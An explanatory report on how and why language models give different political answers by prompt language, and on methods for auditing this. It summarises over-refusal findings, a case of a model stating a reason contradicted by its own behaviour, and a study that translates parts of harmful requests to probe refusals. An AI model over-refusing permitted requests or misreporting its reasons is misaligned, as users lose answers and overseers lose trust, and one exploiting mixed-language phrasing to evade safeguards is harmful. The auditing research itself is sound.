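# Why language models answer political questions differently in different languages, and how to audit the difference

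## How the language of a question can change the answer

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on them, and people all over the world ask these chatbots political questions in their own languages. A question that gets a direct answer in one language may get a refusal or an answer with a different emphasis in another. Researchers study these differences through audits, asking a model equivalent questions in two or more languages and comparing the replies.

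University researchers asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, according to *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, a July report for the Associated Press (Tang, 2026). ChatGPT replied that it is "not generally considered one", in the news agency's paraphrase. When they asked in Chinese, it replied in Chinese that "it depends on how you define 'democracy.'" Both replies address the question, and neither is plainly false. But someone reading the English reply learns how most people classify China, while someone reading the Chinese reply learns that the classification is open to dispute.

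Two replies cannot establish a pattern, since a chatbot may word its answer differently each time. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes many such comparisons and argues that government control of the news, which shapes the text from which models learn, explains much of what they showed. This is one of several possible causes, because many components process a question before the user sees an answer.

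### From the question to the answer

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the question into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. The model works only with the number assigned to each token. Developers build the tokenizer's vocabulary from sample text that contains far more of some languages than of others, and *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) links this imbalance to the under-representation of some languages in the vocabulary. A common English word usually gets its own token, while a common word in a less represented language may be split into four or five.

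The usual measure of this is the token premium:

token premium = tokens in a text in a given language ÷ tokens in the same text in English

At a premium of 2, as *Inherited Weights* (2026) explains, the same content costs twice as much wherever a company charges by the token. It also takes up twice as much of the context window, the limited stretch of text a model can process at once. In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026), Bengali had a premium of 1.56 with the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was also used for the GPT-5 family according to *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026). With the tokenizers of two other models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, it was about 4.5. The alphabet is only part of the explanation. Yoruba, which uses Latin letters, had the highest premium of any language tested with GPT-4o's tokenizer.

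If a language needs many more tokens to express the same text, the early part of a long conversation can fall out of the context window. This doesn't obviously explain why a ten-word question about democracy would get a warmer answer. For political content, the tokens that two languages share probably matter more. Chinese and English use different tokens, which Waight and colleagues give as a reason to expect answers in Chinese to depend more heavily on Chinese training text than answers in English do.

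The tokens then enter the model itself, which consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. (When a developer publishes the weights, so that anyone can run the model on their own machines, the model is "open-weight".) The weights first take shape in pre-training. The developer feeds in passages from an enormous body of text, the pre-training corpus, much of it from the web. The model predicts each next token, and after each batch of predictions a procedure adjusts the weights slightly so that the correct tokens become more probable. What comes out is a device for estimating

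P(next token | all the tokens so far)

where the vertical bar means "given". The user's question is part of what stands to the right of the bar. A question in Chinese and its English translation therefore set the model two different problems, and the likeliest continuation of each depends on what tended to follow similar text in the corpus. If Chinese web pages about China's political system mostly repeat official wording, then official wording is a likely continuation of a Chinese question about it. Such wording can come from state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government has scripted or curated, whoever publishes it.

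Models carry over only part of what they learn in one language to others, so a model may state a fact correctly in English and get it wrong in another language. Cross-lingual consistency is the degree to which a model gives the same answer to translations of one question.

After estimating the probabilities, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The choice usually involves some randomness, so the same question can get different answers even within one language, and a careful auditor asks each question more than once.

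A pre-trained model can continue a text, but it does not reliably answer questions until developers teach it to in post-training. They train it on sample conversations, collect ratings of its replies from people or other models, and adjust its weights towards the replies that scored well. The model learns how to answer, including how readily to take a side on a contested subject, and it learns to refuse certain requests. It may also learn to refuse harmless requests that resemble them, which researchers call over-refusal. If most of the examples are in English, these habits may transfer unevenly, making the model stricter in some languages than in others. Chris Russell, who studies AI policy at the Oxford Internet Institute, notes in BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds* that the methods for building safeguards do not work equally well in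 every language.

The company that runs a chatbot can alter its political answers without any new training. Usually it places hidden instructions, known as a system prompt, ahead of whatever the user types. These may set the tone, ask for balance on political topics or tell the model to reply in the user's language. An instruction in English to present several points of view may have less effect on a reply in Tamil, particularly if post-training included little Tamil. Waight and colleagues mention that xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, acknowledged that a change to Grok's response software had steered it towards a specific political topic. They add that a company could translate questions without the user seeing. The difference between languages might then disappear, although the influence of the training text would remain.

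Hidden instructions are also why it matters how an auditor reaches a model. Questions sent through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program communicate with another, often bypass the consumer app's system prompt, so the same model may answer them differently.

Many chatbots can search the web before they reply. The software writes a search query, retrieves pages and puts passages from them into the context window, where they influence the answer. A query in Turkish will mostly return Turkish pages, from outlets with their own emphases and omissions. Answers to the same question in two languages can therefore differ because the software retrieved different articles, even if the model's weights contain no slant.

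Finally, the company may run a moderation classifier, a separate program that scores a text for risk and blocks it if the score exceeds a threshold. One classifier may check the prompt before the model processes it, and another may check the reply before the user sees it. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and a harmless question about a banned party scores 0.3 in English and 0.6 in Urdu. The English speaker gets an answer but the Urdu speaker gets a stock apology, although the model would have answered both. Engineers measure a classifier's mistakes by its false positive rate, which is the share of harmless items it flags, and its false negative rate, which is the share of harmful items it lets through. Either rate can vary by language.

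### Whether a model answers, and how

These mechanisms produce two kinds of difference that users can observe. Answer availability is whether the user receives a substantive answer. A refusal, a change of subject, a blocked reply and an off-topic reply all count as no answer. Framing is what an answer stresses, what it leaves out, what it calls things and whom it favours. In the ChatGPT example, the answer was available in both languages but the framing differed.

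How often a model refuses political questions and how slanted its answers are can vary independently. Imagine a model that answers all of 100 political questions in both English and Russian, but excuses the Russian government whenever the question is in Russian. An audit that only counted refusals would miss this bias. A second model might refuse 60 of the 100 questions in each language and answer the other 40 evenly. It would not be very useful for political questions, but it would treat both groups of users alike. It would therefore meet a standard of language parity, which means equal treatment of equivalent questions in different languages, judged by a criterion the auditor has stated in advance. A third model might refuse 10 questions in English and 60 in Russian, but answer the rest fairly. Its Russian-speaking users would have good reason to complain, and an audit that compared only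 the answers would miss the difference in refusals.

When auditors compare framing, the way they handle refusals affects the result. On the web page *Model Audit*, Waight and colleagues repeat part of their work with newer models. They compare replies using LLM judges, which are language models that grade the answers of other models. Each judge reads a reply to the Chinese prompt and a reply to the English prompt, both in the same language after machine translation, and picks the one that reflects better on the leader, country or institution in question. The original procedure included refusals, which typically lost to the substantive answer in the other language. A difference in whether a model answered could therefore be counted as a difference in framing. For the newer models, the researchers left out every prompt that a model had refused in either language. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had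 refused 23.8% of the prompts in at least one language, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro had refused 22.5%.

Leaving out refusals can also hide differences between languages. If a model refuses the most sensitive questions in one language, only the milder ones can be compared, and the framing may look more equal than it would have if the model had answered everything.

DeepSeek V4 Pro also shows that a small difference between languages does not mean the model is balanced. On questions about China, the judges favoured the reply to the Chinese prompt 59% of the time on average, where 50% would mean no difference. The gap is small because the model's English replies already lean strongly towards the Chinese government, describing the political system with the official phrase "whole-process people's democracy". Comparing two languages measures only how far apart the answers are. To find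 out whether both lean the same way, an auditor needs an outside standard, such as the answers of other models or a reference text.

### Language, country and location

The prompt language is the language the question is written in. It is easy to confuse with the country the question is about and with the user's location. The three often go together, since people in Thailand tend to ask about Thailand in Thai, but a model or the software around it can respond to each separately.

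The Associated Press article that contains the ChatGPT example is mainly about a test that varied the country being criticized. Meta's Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, asked ten commercial models for political criticism, such as pamphlets and limericks about those in power. According to Tang, the requests were in English and came from a user in Australia. They concerned five countries that restrict criticism of the authorities, among them China and Thailand, and five that permit it, among them Chile and Japan. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reported for *Fortune* that the models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the others. Neither the prompt language nor the user's location can explain that gap, because both stayed the same. In the ChatGPT example, the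 language changed and the country was always China. News reports have presented the two results as signs of one problem. The results may share a cause, but neither is evidence for the other.

A company can also infer a user's location from their internet address or account settings, whatever language the question is in. It may then apply local legal restrictions, favour local pages in a web search or withhold a feature. A Chinese speaker in Toronto and one in Shanghai can therefore type the same sentence and reach different versions of a service, if it is open to both.

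Suppose a Thai student in Brisbane asks a chatbot, in Thai, for a leaflet criticising Thailand's king, and the chatbot refuses. The refusal might come from weak safeguards training in Thai, from a general reluctance to criticise that king, or from an account that the student opened in Bangkok. To find out which, an auditor changes one thing at a time. Making the same request in English tests the effect of language, asking in Thai about the president of Chile tests the effect of the country, and repeating the original request from an account and connection in a third country tests the effect of location. These tests may not be enough, because the effects can combine. For example, a model might refuse only when the request is both in Thai and about the Thai king. To detect this, the auditor can ask about both leaders in both languages and check whether switching from English to Thai raises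 refusals more for the king than for the president.

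## What equal treatment across languages can mean

Auditors can define language parity in at least four ways: the model answers equally often in two languages, it is right equally often, it frames its answers similarly, or the moderation classifier around it makes mistakes at equal rates. A system can do well by one definition and badly by another.

### Four criteria and their formulas

Equal availability compares answer rates. For any language L,

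answer rate(L) = questions that receive a substantive answer in L ÷ questions asked in L

Suppose an auditor asks a model the same 200 questions in English and in Turkish, and it answers 190 in English and 152 in Turkish. The answer rates are 95% and 76%, and there are two ways to compare them:

difference = 95% − 76% = 19 percentage points

ratio = 76% ÷ 95% = 0.8

Turkish speakers get 19 fewer answers per hundred questions than English speakers, a drop of one fifth. The choice of measure matters more when refusals are rare. If a model answers 99% of questions in English and 96% in Turkish, the difference is 3 points and the ratio is 0.97. Both look negligible, but Turkish speakers get four times as many refusals. A careful auditor therefore publishes both rates along with any summary of them.

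Equal accuracy applies to questions with a known correct answer:

accuracy(L) = correct answers in L ÷ factual questions asked in L

Some auditors instead calculate accuracy from only the questions the model answered, which can reverse the ranking of two languages. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions about electoral law in each language. In English it answers all 100 and gets 80 right, while in Swahili it answers 50 and gets 45 right. Out of all questions, accuracy is 80% in English and 45% in Swahili, which is how often someone who asks can expect a correct answer. Out of answered questions, it is 80% in English and 90% in Swahili, which is how far they can trust an answer once they get one.

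Equal framing requires a score for each answer. Let s(q, L) be the score of the answer to question q in language L, running from −1 for an answer strongly against the government concerned to +1 for one strongly in its favour. Over n questions that the model answered in both languages,

mean framing gap = sum of [s(q, L₁) − s(q, L₂)] ÷ n

If the Russian answers average +0.3 and the English ones −0.2, the mean gap is 0.5. But gaps in opposite directions cancel out. If the Russian answer is 0.5 higher on half of the questions and 0.5 lower on the rest, the mean gap is zero, although no pair of answers matches. Averaging the sizes of the gaps, ignoring their signs, gives 0.5. In practice this average is never quite zero, because a model's replies vary even within one language, so the auditor has to compare it with the gap between repeated replies in the same language.

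Equal classifier errors involve two rates:

false positive rate(L) = harmless items flagged in L ÷ all harmless items in L

false negative rate(L) = harmful items let through in L ÷ all harmful items in L

Suppose the company runs the classifier on 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful prompts in English, and the same numbers in Urdu. In English it flags 20 of the harmless prompts (2%) and misses 10 of the harmful ones (10%). In Urdu it flags 80 harmless prompts (8%) and also misses 10 harmful ones (10%). It misses harmful prompts equally often in both languages, but it wrongly flags harmless ones four times as often in Urdu. The company could raise the Urdu threshold until the classifier flags only 20 harmless prompts, but then it would miss more harmful ones, perhaps 30 of the 100. As long as the classifier is worse at telling harmful text from harmless in Urdu than in English, moving the threshold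 can equalise one kind of error but not both.

### Parity without quality

The table shows four invented systems, each asked the same 100 factual questions in English and in Hindi. Each cell gives the English figure first.

| System | Answered | Correct | Mean framing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 / 90 | 81 / 54 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| B | 90 / 90 | 81 / 81 | −0.1 / +0.4 |
| C | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
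| D | 90 / 90 | 30 / 30 | +0.6 / +0.6 |

System A would pass an audit of refusals because it replies to Hindi and English speakers equally often, but 36 of its 90 Hindi replies are wrong, compared with 9 in English. System B is equally accurate in both languages, but its Hindi answers still favour the government, which it can do by mentioning different true facts.

Systems C and D meet all the criteria in the table, although C refuses nearly everything and D misleads everyone to the same degree and in the same direction. A company could also close a gap between languages by making its English service worse. An auditor can rule this out by adding a minimum to the criterion. For example, the model must answer at least 90% of the questions in every language, and no two languages may differ by more than 5 points.

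### Equal to what?

Many comparisons use English as the baseline and report how far answers in other languages differ from it. This treats the English answer as the correct one. But English-language text has its own emphases and gaps, and a model may know more about Thai local government in Thai than in English. If it scores 80% on that subject in Thai and 60% in English, the English answers need fixing. English answers can also be slanted, as with the DeepSeek model whose English replies used the Chinese government's phrase for its political system.

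Comparing each language only with English can also hide differences between the other languages. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions in English, 70% in Hindi and 90% in Urdu. Hindi and Urdu each differ from English by 10 percentage points but from each other by 20, and the gap between Hindi and Urdu matters most in an audit of answers about Kashmir.

An all-pairs comparison matches every language against every other, so no language is privileged. For k languages there are k(k − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so ten languages make 45. With so many pairs, a few will look unequal by chance. The method also can't detect an error that all the languages share.

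To judge accuracy, an auditor needs an expert answer key, which is a list of the facts an adequate answer must contain, written by specialists before anyone sees the model's replies. Keys are expensive, and their fairness depends on which experts are chosen. They work well for electoral law. For a territorial dispute, historians from the two countries may not agree on a list, and the key may have to record their disagreement. A sensible audit uses a key to check accuracy and compares all pairs of languages to check framing and availability.

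### Should the answer be the same everywhere?

So far we have assumed that equivalent questions deserve equivalent answers. Some people prefer answers that fit the laws, customs and opinions of the language's speakers.

The case for uniform answers can draw on human rights law, as the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) does. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information, and laws that punish criticism of the authorities are incompatible with it. The Board argues that a model that reflects such laws extends them to people who do not live under them. Its argument is about countries, but it also applies to languages, since a Thai speaker in Melbourne has the same right to an answer as her English-speaking neighbour.

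Supporters of local adaptation can reply that every answer reflects some point of view. A "universal" answer based mostly on English text carries English speakers' assumptions, so giving it to everyone is hardly neutral. Governments also consistently ask for more than systems translated into their language, according to OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), which says that AI should respect local laws and reflect "cultural norms and values". OpenAI is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026) reports that the company was also working with the Abu Dhabi company G42 on a version for the United Arab Emirates, fitted to the country's dialect, culture and laws.

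OpenAI tries to draw a line between the two positions. It writes that localization may affect language or tone, "but it cannot change the substance or balance ...". If the law requires ChatGPT to omit something, ChatGPT must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. This notice is valuable because the user then knows to look elsewhere, but the reply still lacks the information.

Local adaptation has another problem when language triggers it. Arabic is an official language in more than twenty countries with different laws, and the people who write in it include exiles, minorities and supporters of every party. *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026) reports that, under OpenAI's current rules, users may ask for a particular viewpoint but the model should not infer one from their presumed preferences. Guessing a user's politics from their language seems to be an inference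 of this kind.

### Four hard cases

The correct answer to a question about voting rules depends on the voter's country, which the language of the question may not reveal. People in Austria and Germany would both ask "How old must I be to vote in a national election?" in German, but the answer is 16 in Austria and 18 in Germany. A good reply in any language is either a question about which country the user means or an answer that names the country assumed. If the question names the country, the answer should be the same in every language.

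Using the same name for a disputed place in every language would be a mistake. English speakers call a group of islands in the South Atlantic the Falklands, and Spanish speakers call them the Malvinas, including Spanish speakers with no interest in the dispute. An auditor who counted this difference as a framing gap would be penalising the model for using the ordinary Spanish name. The model's account of the dispute should stay the same in both languages, namely that Britain governs the islands and Argentina claims them.

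Adapting answers to the prevailing opinion in each language is especially harmful when the subject is a massacre whose classification is disputed. International courts have ruled that the killing of about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995 was genocide, but many Serbian politicians reject the word. Bosnian and Serbian are so close that speakers of one can easily read the other, yet a model that followed opinion in each language would give them different accounts of the same killings. A model can report in both languages that Serbian politicians dispute the term, since that is also a fact, but it should give the same death toll and court rulings in both.

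Answers to moral questions can reasonably differ more between languages. In the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) gives "Should euthanasia be legal?" as an example of a question on which the model should generally present laws, social norms and differing cultural perspectives without taking a side. A Dutch reply might reasonably begin with the Dutch law that permits euthanasia and a Polish reply with the Polish law that forbids it, but both should contain the main arguments for and against. Answering "yes" in Dutch and "no" in Polish would flatter the majority in each country. OpenAI makes an exception for fundamental human rights violations such as slavery, which the model should call wrong regardless of local customs.

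These cases suggest that an auditor should decide in advance, for each question, which parts of an answer must match across languages and which may vary. The facts and the model's willingness to answer must match, while vocabulary, examples and the order of topics can usually vary.

### The Oversight Board's test of political criticism

The Oversight Board's study, published in July 2026, applies the criterion of equal availability, although it compares countries rather than languages. In March 2026 the Board sent seven types of request to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two types asked for critical material, either a protest flyer or a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two asked for a justification or satirical endorsement of violence. Each request named one of four targets, such as a named leader or the government in general,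 in one of ten jurisdictions, and the Board sent it to each model five times. Of the 14,000 requests, 13,524 produced a usable reply.

Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five jurisdictions, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US, have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The refusal rates given earlier, 34% for the restrictive group and 14% for the permissive group, cover only the requests for critical material. The rate for China was 45%, which *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) calls "whopping". After allowing for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times higher for the restrictive group. The confidence interval runs from 2.75 to 27.1, so the direction of the difference is much more certain than its size.

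The averages conceal large differences between models. These are the refusal rates for critical material that the Oversight Board gives in its text:

| Model | Permissive jurisdictions | Restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
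| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 Fast both treat the two groups almost equally, but GPT-5.2 refused nearly a quarter of the requests and Grok 4 Fast refused none. The models refused 94% of requests involving violence for permissive jurisdictions and 92% for restrictive ones. Most people may want equal refusal for requests of this kind.

Taiwan doesn't fit the pattern. It protects political speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of the requests for critical material about Taiwan, against 47.5% for the other permissive jurisdictions. Restrictive laws in the place concerned can't explain that. (In the Board's breakdown for Taiwan, the figures for Google's and DeepSeek's models seem to have changed places, since averaging them reproduces the rates given elsewhere for the other company's models.)

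The numbers also depend on how the Board defined refusal. It counted a neutral flyer as a refusal, along with any reply to an opinion question that gave both sides without a final yes or no. By this measure, the models refused 41% of opinion questions about each group. Under this report's definition of answer availability, a balanced discussion of whether Turkey's president has done a good job would count as an answer.

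When models did give opinions, they were more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive jurisdictions. Many of these replies were warnings about the danger to the user rather than expressions of sympathy for those governments. Of the 232 replies advising against protest in restrictive jurisdictions, 133 mentioned risk, compared with 18 of 145 for permissive ones.

The Board used only English prompts so that a model's weaker command of some languages would not distort the comparison between jurisdictions. The study therefore does not show whether a request in Thai for a flyer about the Thai king would fare better or worse than the same request in English. The Board also switched off the cloud providers' optional safety filters, so the results provide little information about moderation classifiers.

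The Board lists biases in the training data, side effects of post-training and company decisions about legal risk as possible causes, but says it cannot tell them apart. It suggests that weak associations in the training data might explain some of the differences, while post-training more probably explains the most consistent behaviour. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Board member Suzor writes that inadequate due diligence could account for many of the effects without any deliberate censorship.

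The models' explanations don't help, because they can contradict what the models do. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer about Xi Jinping, sometimes on the grounds that it would not make one about any political leader, but it produced all five flyers requested about Donald Trump.

### What developers promise

OpenAI and Anthropic both promise political even-handedness in their published rules. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to take an objective point of view by default, present the strongest arguments for each position, and apply the same standards across similar situations. It lists refusing to engage with controversial topics as a possible way of steering users, so the promise covers whether a model answers as well as how it frames the answer. But the model should also give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and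 evidential support", and OpenAI does not specify whose acceptance counts, even though a view that most people hold in Turkey may be marginal in Brazil.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026, organising it around five values set out in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Objectivity remains the default, although 林 reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the new rules. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision adds a default on following relevant social norms, which supporters of local adaptation could cite.

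OpenAI's clearest commitment about language concerns localization. It limits what the company may change when it adapts products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. It does not cover differences that a model has picked up from its training text without anyone deciding to adapt anything.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says Claude should be fair to people across the political spectrum, offer balanced information and prefer neutral terms. It adds that what people consider appropriate on political subjects "may vary across regions and cultures". The passage on political topics does not mention the language of the question. Elsewhere, the document makes replying in the user's language a default, but this default does not specify what the reply should contain.

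Anthropic also tested its promise in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), which used 1,350 pairs of prompts that approached a topic from opposing political sides and graded whether models helped both sides equally well. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%. The test focused on current political debate in the United States and, as Anthropic notes, did not assess international contexts. A high score means that Claude treats American Democrats and Republicans alike, but Claude could still give Turkish and English speakers different accounts of Turkish politics.

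## Choosing questions, translations and points of access

After choosing a criterion, an auditor has to decide what to ask, in which languages, and through which version of the chatbot. Any of these choices can create or hide a difference between languages.

### What to ask

Events that a government censors are the obvious place to start. If a model describes the killing of protesters in Beijing in June 1989 when asked in English but refuses in Chinese, answer availability differs, and historians know enough about the event to check what the model writes. But twenty such questions can't show how often ordinary users meet a refusal, because the auditor chose them as likely to reveal a problem. Developers also know the famous cases and may have trained a model on them specifically.

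Contested narratives are better suited to studying framing. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 issues, including Kashmir and the Aegean islands that Turkey and Greece dispute. Seven issues involved countries with different languages. When the researchers asked about these in both languages, the models switched sides in 36.7% of cases. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, favoured Greece in Greek and Turkey in Turkish. Such a switch shows that the model is inconsistent, but it doesn't show which reply is worse, because there is no agreed answer.

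Leading questions need separate treatment. According to Odessa Journal, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, audited four chatbots and found references to Russian state or pro-Kremlin media in slightly over 10% of answers to neutral questions about the war in Ukraine and about 25% of answers to manipulative ones. If an auditor's Spanish set contained more manipulative questions than the English set, the auditor would find a language gap caused by the questions.

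Answers about election procedure can be checked against written rules. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, asked six models 15 ordinary voter questions and five questions with a misleading premise for each of ten US states, in English and Spanish. They first compiled full answers to the ordinary questions from official sources. The models answered these questions accurately and completely 71% of the time in English and 55% in Spanish, mostly because the Spanish replies left out more, such as a deadline or the option of a provisional ballot. On the misleading questions, the models rejected the false claim in 91% of English replies and 89% of Spanish ones, so an audit using only those questions would have found almost no difference between the languages.

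Questions about procedure show little about political slant, and their results date quickly and depend on which questions the auditor picks. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. The States United Democracy Center asked ChatGPT its own set of election questions and found that the rate of verifiable errors fell from 8.2% in fall 2025 to zero that winter. Both results can be right because the two organisations asked different questions.

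Real users' queries are closer to what people experience. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) translated 370 conversations from WildChat, a collection of such queries, into 11 languages. They chose the conversations partly by moderation score, so the sample does not represent everyday use. Comparing Turkish speakers' real queries with English speakers' would not work, because the two groups ask about different subjects. Translating the English queries into Turkish removes that problem but produces questions that no Turkish speaker wrote.

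All these questions need harmless controls on the same theme. Alongside a question about the 1989 killings, the auditor might ask which buildings stand around Tiananmen Square. Suppose a model refuses as follows:

| | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Question about the killings | 60% | 10% |
| Harmless control | 20% | 5% |

The Chinese refusal rate for the sensitive question is 50 points higher, but the model also refuses the control 15 points more often in Chinese. Subtracting one from the other gives

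(60 − 10) − (20 − 5) = 35 points

as the part of the gap specific to the sensitive subject. The other 15 points might come from a keyword filter that reacts to the name of the square, or from general over-refusal in Chinese.

*We're Cooked!* (2026) asked models, in English and 16 other languages, to translate a recipe into the language of "the enemy", "the aggressor", "the coloniser" or "the neighbour", without naming a country. "Neighbour" is the neutral control for the hostile words, and a pancake recipe is the control for dishes associated with a particular country. If a model picks the same language for the neighbour as for the enemy, the hostile word can't have determined its choice.

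### Which languages to compare

Suppose an auditor compares English, French and German with Hindi, Thai and Bengali and finds more refusals in the second group. The two groups differ in script and in the amount of text available on the web, and Thai also belongs to a different language family from the rest, so the result has several possible explanations. A better selection breaks up these associations:

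| Language | Family | Script | Web text | Countries where widely used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Indo-European | Latin | much | many |
| Russian | Indo-European | Cyrillic | much | several |
| Bengali | Indo-European | Bengali | little | two |
| Japanese | Japonic | Japanese | much | one |
| Vietnamese | Austroasiatic | Latin | moderate | one |
| Swahili | Atlantic-Congo | Latin | little | several |

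If refusals are common in Bengali and Swahili but rare in Russian and Japanese, scarce training text explains this better than an unfamiliar script does. The number of countries where a language is used matters because text in a language used mainly in one country reflects that country's media and laws. Researchers have also used this fact to study the effect of state media.

Every pair of languages in the table differs in more than one respect. Serbian comes closer to isolating the effect of script, because people write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters and an auditor can ask the same sentence in each. Hindi and Urdu are also useful because they largely share everyday grammar and vocabulary but use different scripts, though their political vocabulary and press also differ. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) is a larger audit, covering 16 languages from nine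 families and eight writing systems.

### Translating the questions

Machine translation of whole sentences is cheap and handles every question the same way, but it can change a question's meaning. Alali and colleagues used Microsoft's Azure translation service for most of their questions, and the translations they print include a political term that changed in translation.

The English question was "Which side is justified in the 'Aegean islands' dispute between Turkey and Greece?", where "justified" means having good reasons. The Turkish version uses *haklı*, meaning "right" or "in the right". The Greek version uses *dikaiónetai*, "is vindicated", a verb for someone whom a court or later events have proved right, so it suggests a verdict in a way the English word does not. Greece presents its case largely as a matter of legal rights, so this wording might lead a model to lean towards Greece,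 whatever the Greek newspapers in its pre-training corpus contain.

An auditor could test this by asking the Greek question again with *échei díkio* ("is right"), which is much closer to the Turkish. If the model still sides with Greece in Greek and with Turkey in Turkish, the connotation of "vindicated" does not explain the difference. If the disagreement disappears, the wording at least partly caused the first result.

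The Russian version of their question about the war in Ukraine has a worse fault. It omits "justified" and reads roughly "Which side came forward in the conflict?" None of the seven models that answered translated questions changed sides on this issue, but that doesn't show a consistent opinion about which side was justified, because the auditor didn't ask about justification in Russian.

Professional translators would catch this error, but their work costs more. They can also choose the terms that the country's newspapers use, and comparing their translation with a second, independent one shows where the choice of terms is debatable. Translators have political views too, so the auditor should give them written instructions on disputed names and publish the final wording.

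Language models can also translate the questions, but they may refuse or soften sensitive ones. When Al Sahili and colleagues tested five models as translators, some replied to safety-related prompts with something like a refusal. An auditor who drops such items without reporting it removes the most sensitive questions from some languages and keeps them in others. The researchers instead retried failed translations and counted those that never succeeded, four out of 6,820 in the two collections they repaired. Passing a format check is still weak evidence that a translation is accurate, and 1.2% of the translations they screened afterwards were still in English.

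An auditor who doesn't read the language can use back-translation as a partial check, having the question translated back into English and comparing the result with the original. This would expose the missing word in Russian, but it could easily miss the problem in Greek because "justified" is a standard dictionary translation of the Greek verb. The usual automatic scores have a similar weakness because they compare strings of letters and penalise harmless synonyms.

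Auditors can also assemble questions from short phrases and check each phrase separately. Amayuelas and colleagues translated 1,770 phrases with a Claude model, then audited them with a pipeline that contained no Claude model. An independent judge gave 88.9% of the phrases its top score for equivalence. This method makes the wording easy to inspect and vary. It works less well in languages where noun endings depend on the noun's role in the sentence, because a phrase that is correct alone may be ungrammatical in the full question.

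### Translating half a request

A model may respond to the language of a question or to particular words in it, and translating the whole question changes both. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) partly separated the two by translating only part of a request. They tested models in October 2026 on harmful requests rather than political questions.

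The researchers divided each request into the words that ask for something, such as "Write a script", and the words that state the harmful content, such as "exploit vulnerabilities". They put each part into English, Chinese or Spanish, which gave nine versions, and left any remaining words in English. They also translated the whole sentence for reference. Automatic checks removed prompts that had lost their meaning or become unreadable, which left 2,693 prompts for each model. The main analysis used the 190 harmful requests that remained in all nine versions.

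The central comparison is between two versions of a request. One has the asking words in Spanish and the harmful content in English, and the other has the reverse. If only the presence of Spanish mattered, a model would refuse both equally often, and the difference between the two refusal rates (the swap) would be zero. In this table, a positive number means the model refused more often when the asking words were in the foreign language than when the harmful content was. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

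| Model | Refusals, all English | Spanish swap, points | Chinese swap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.8% | +5.3 (1.6 to 9.1) | +5.3 (1.1 to 9.5) |
| DeepSeek | 97.4% | +5.3 (1.6 to 8.9) | −0.5 (−2.6 to 1.6) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99.5% | +0.5 (0.0 to 1.6) | +1.6 (−0.5 to 4.2) |
| Mistral Small 4 | 88.4% | +13.7 (8.4 to 18.9) | +2.6 (−3.2 to 8.4) |

Anyone who makes many comparisons will find some large differences by chance. After Zhou and colleagues corrected for this, only Mistral's Spanish swap remained statistically significant. They had added Mistral after seeing the results for Gemini and DeepSeek, so the finding is exploratory, though a second LLM judge gave a similar estimate of 12.1 points.

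A positive swap could also result from the amount of foreign text in the prompt, because the harmful content is usually longer than the asking words, averaging 14.3 characters against 5.3 in the Chinese translations. Poor translation of the harmful content is a less convincing explanation for the positive results in Gemini and DeepSeek. Those results stayed positive among requests where the harmful content survived back-translation better than the asking words did, although these groups were small. The researchers found no clear effect in any model on 50 harmless requests, but a sample of that size could miss one.

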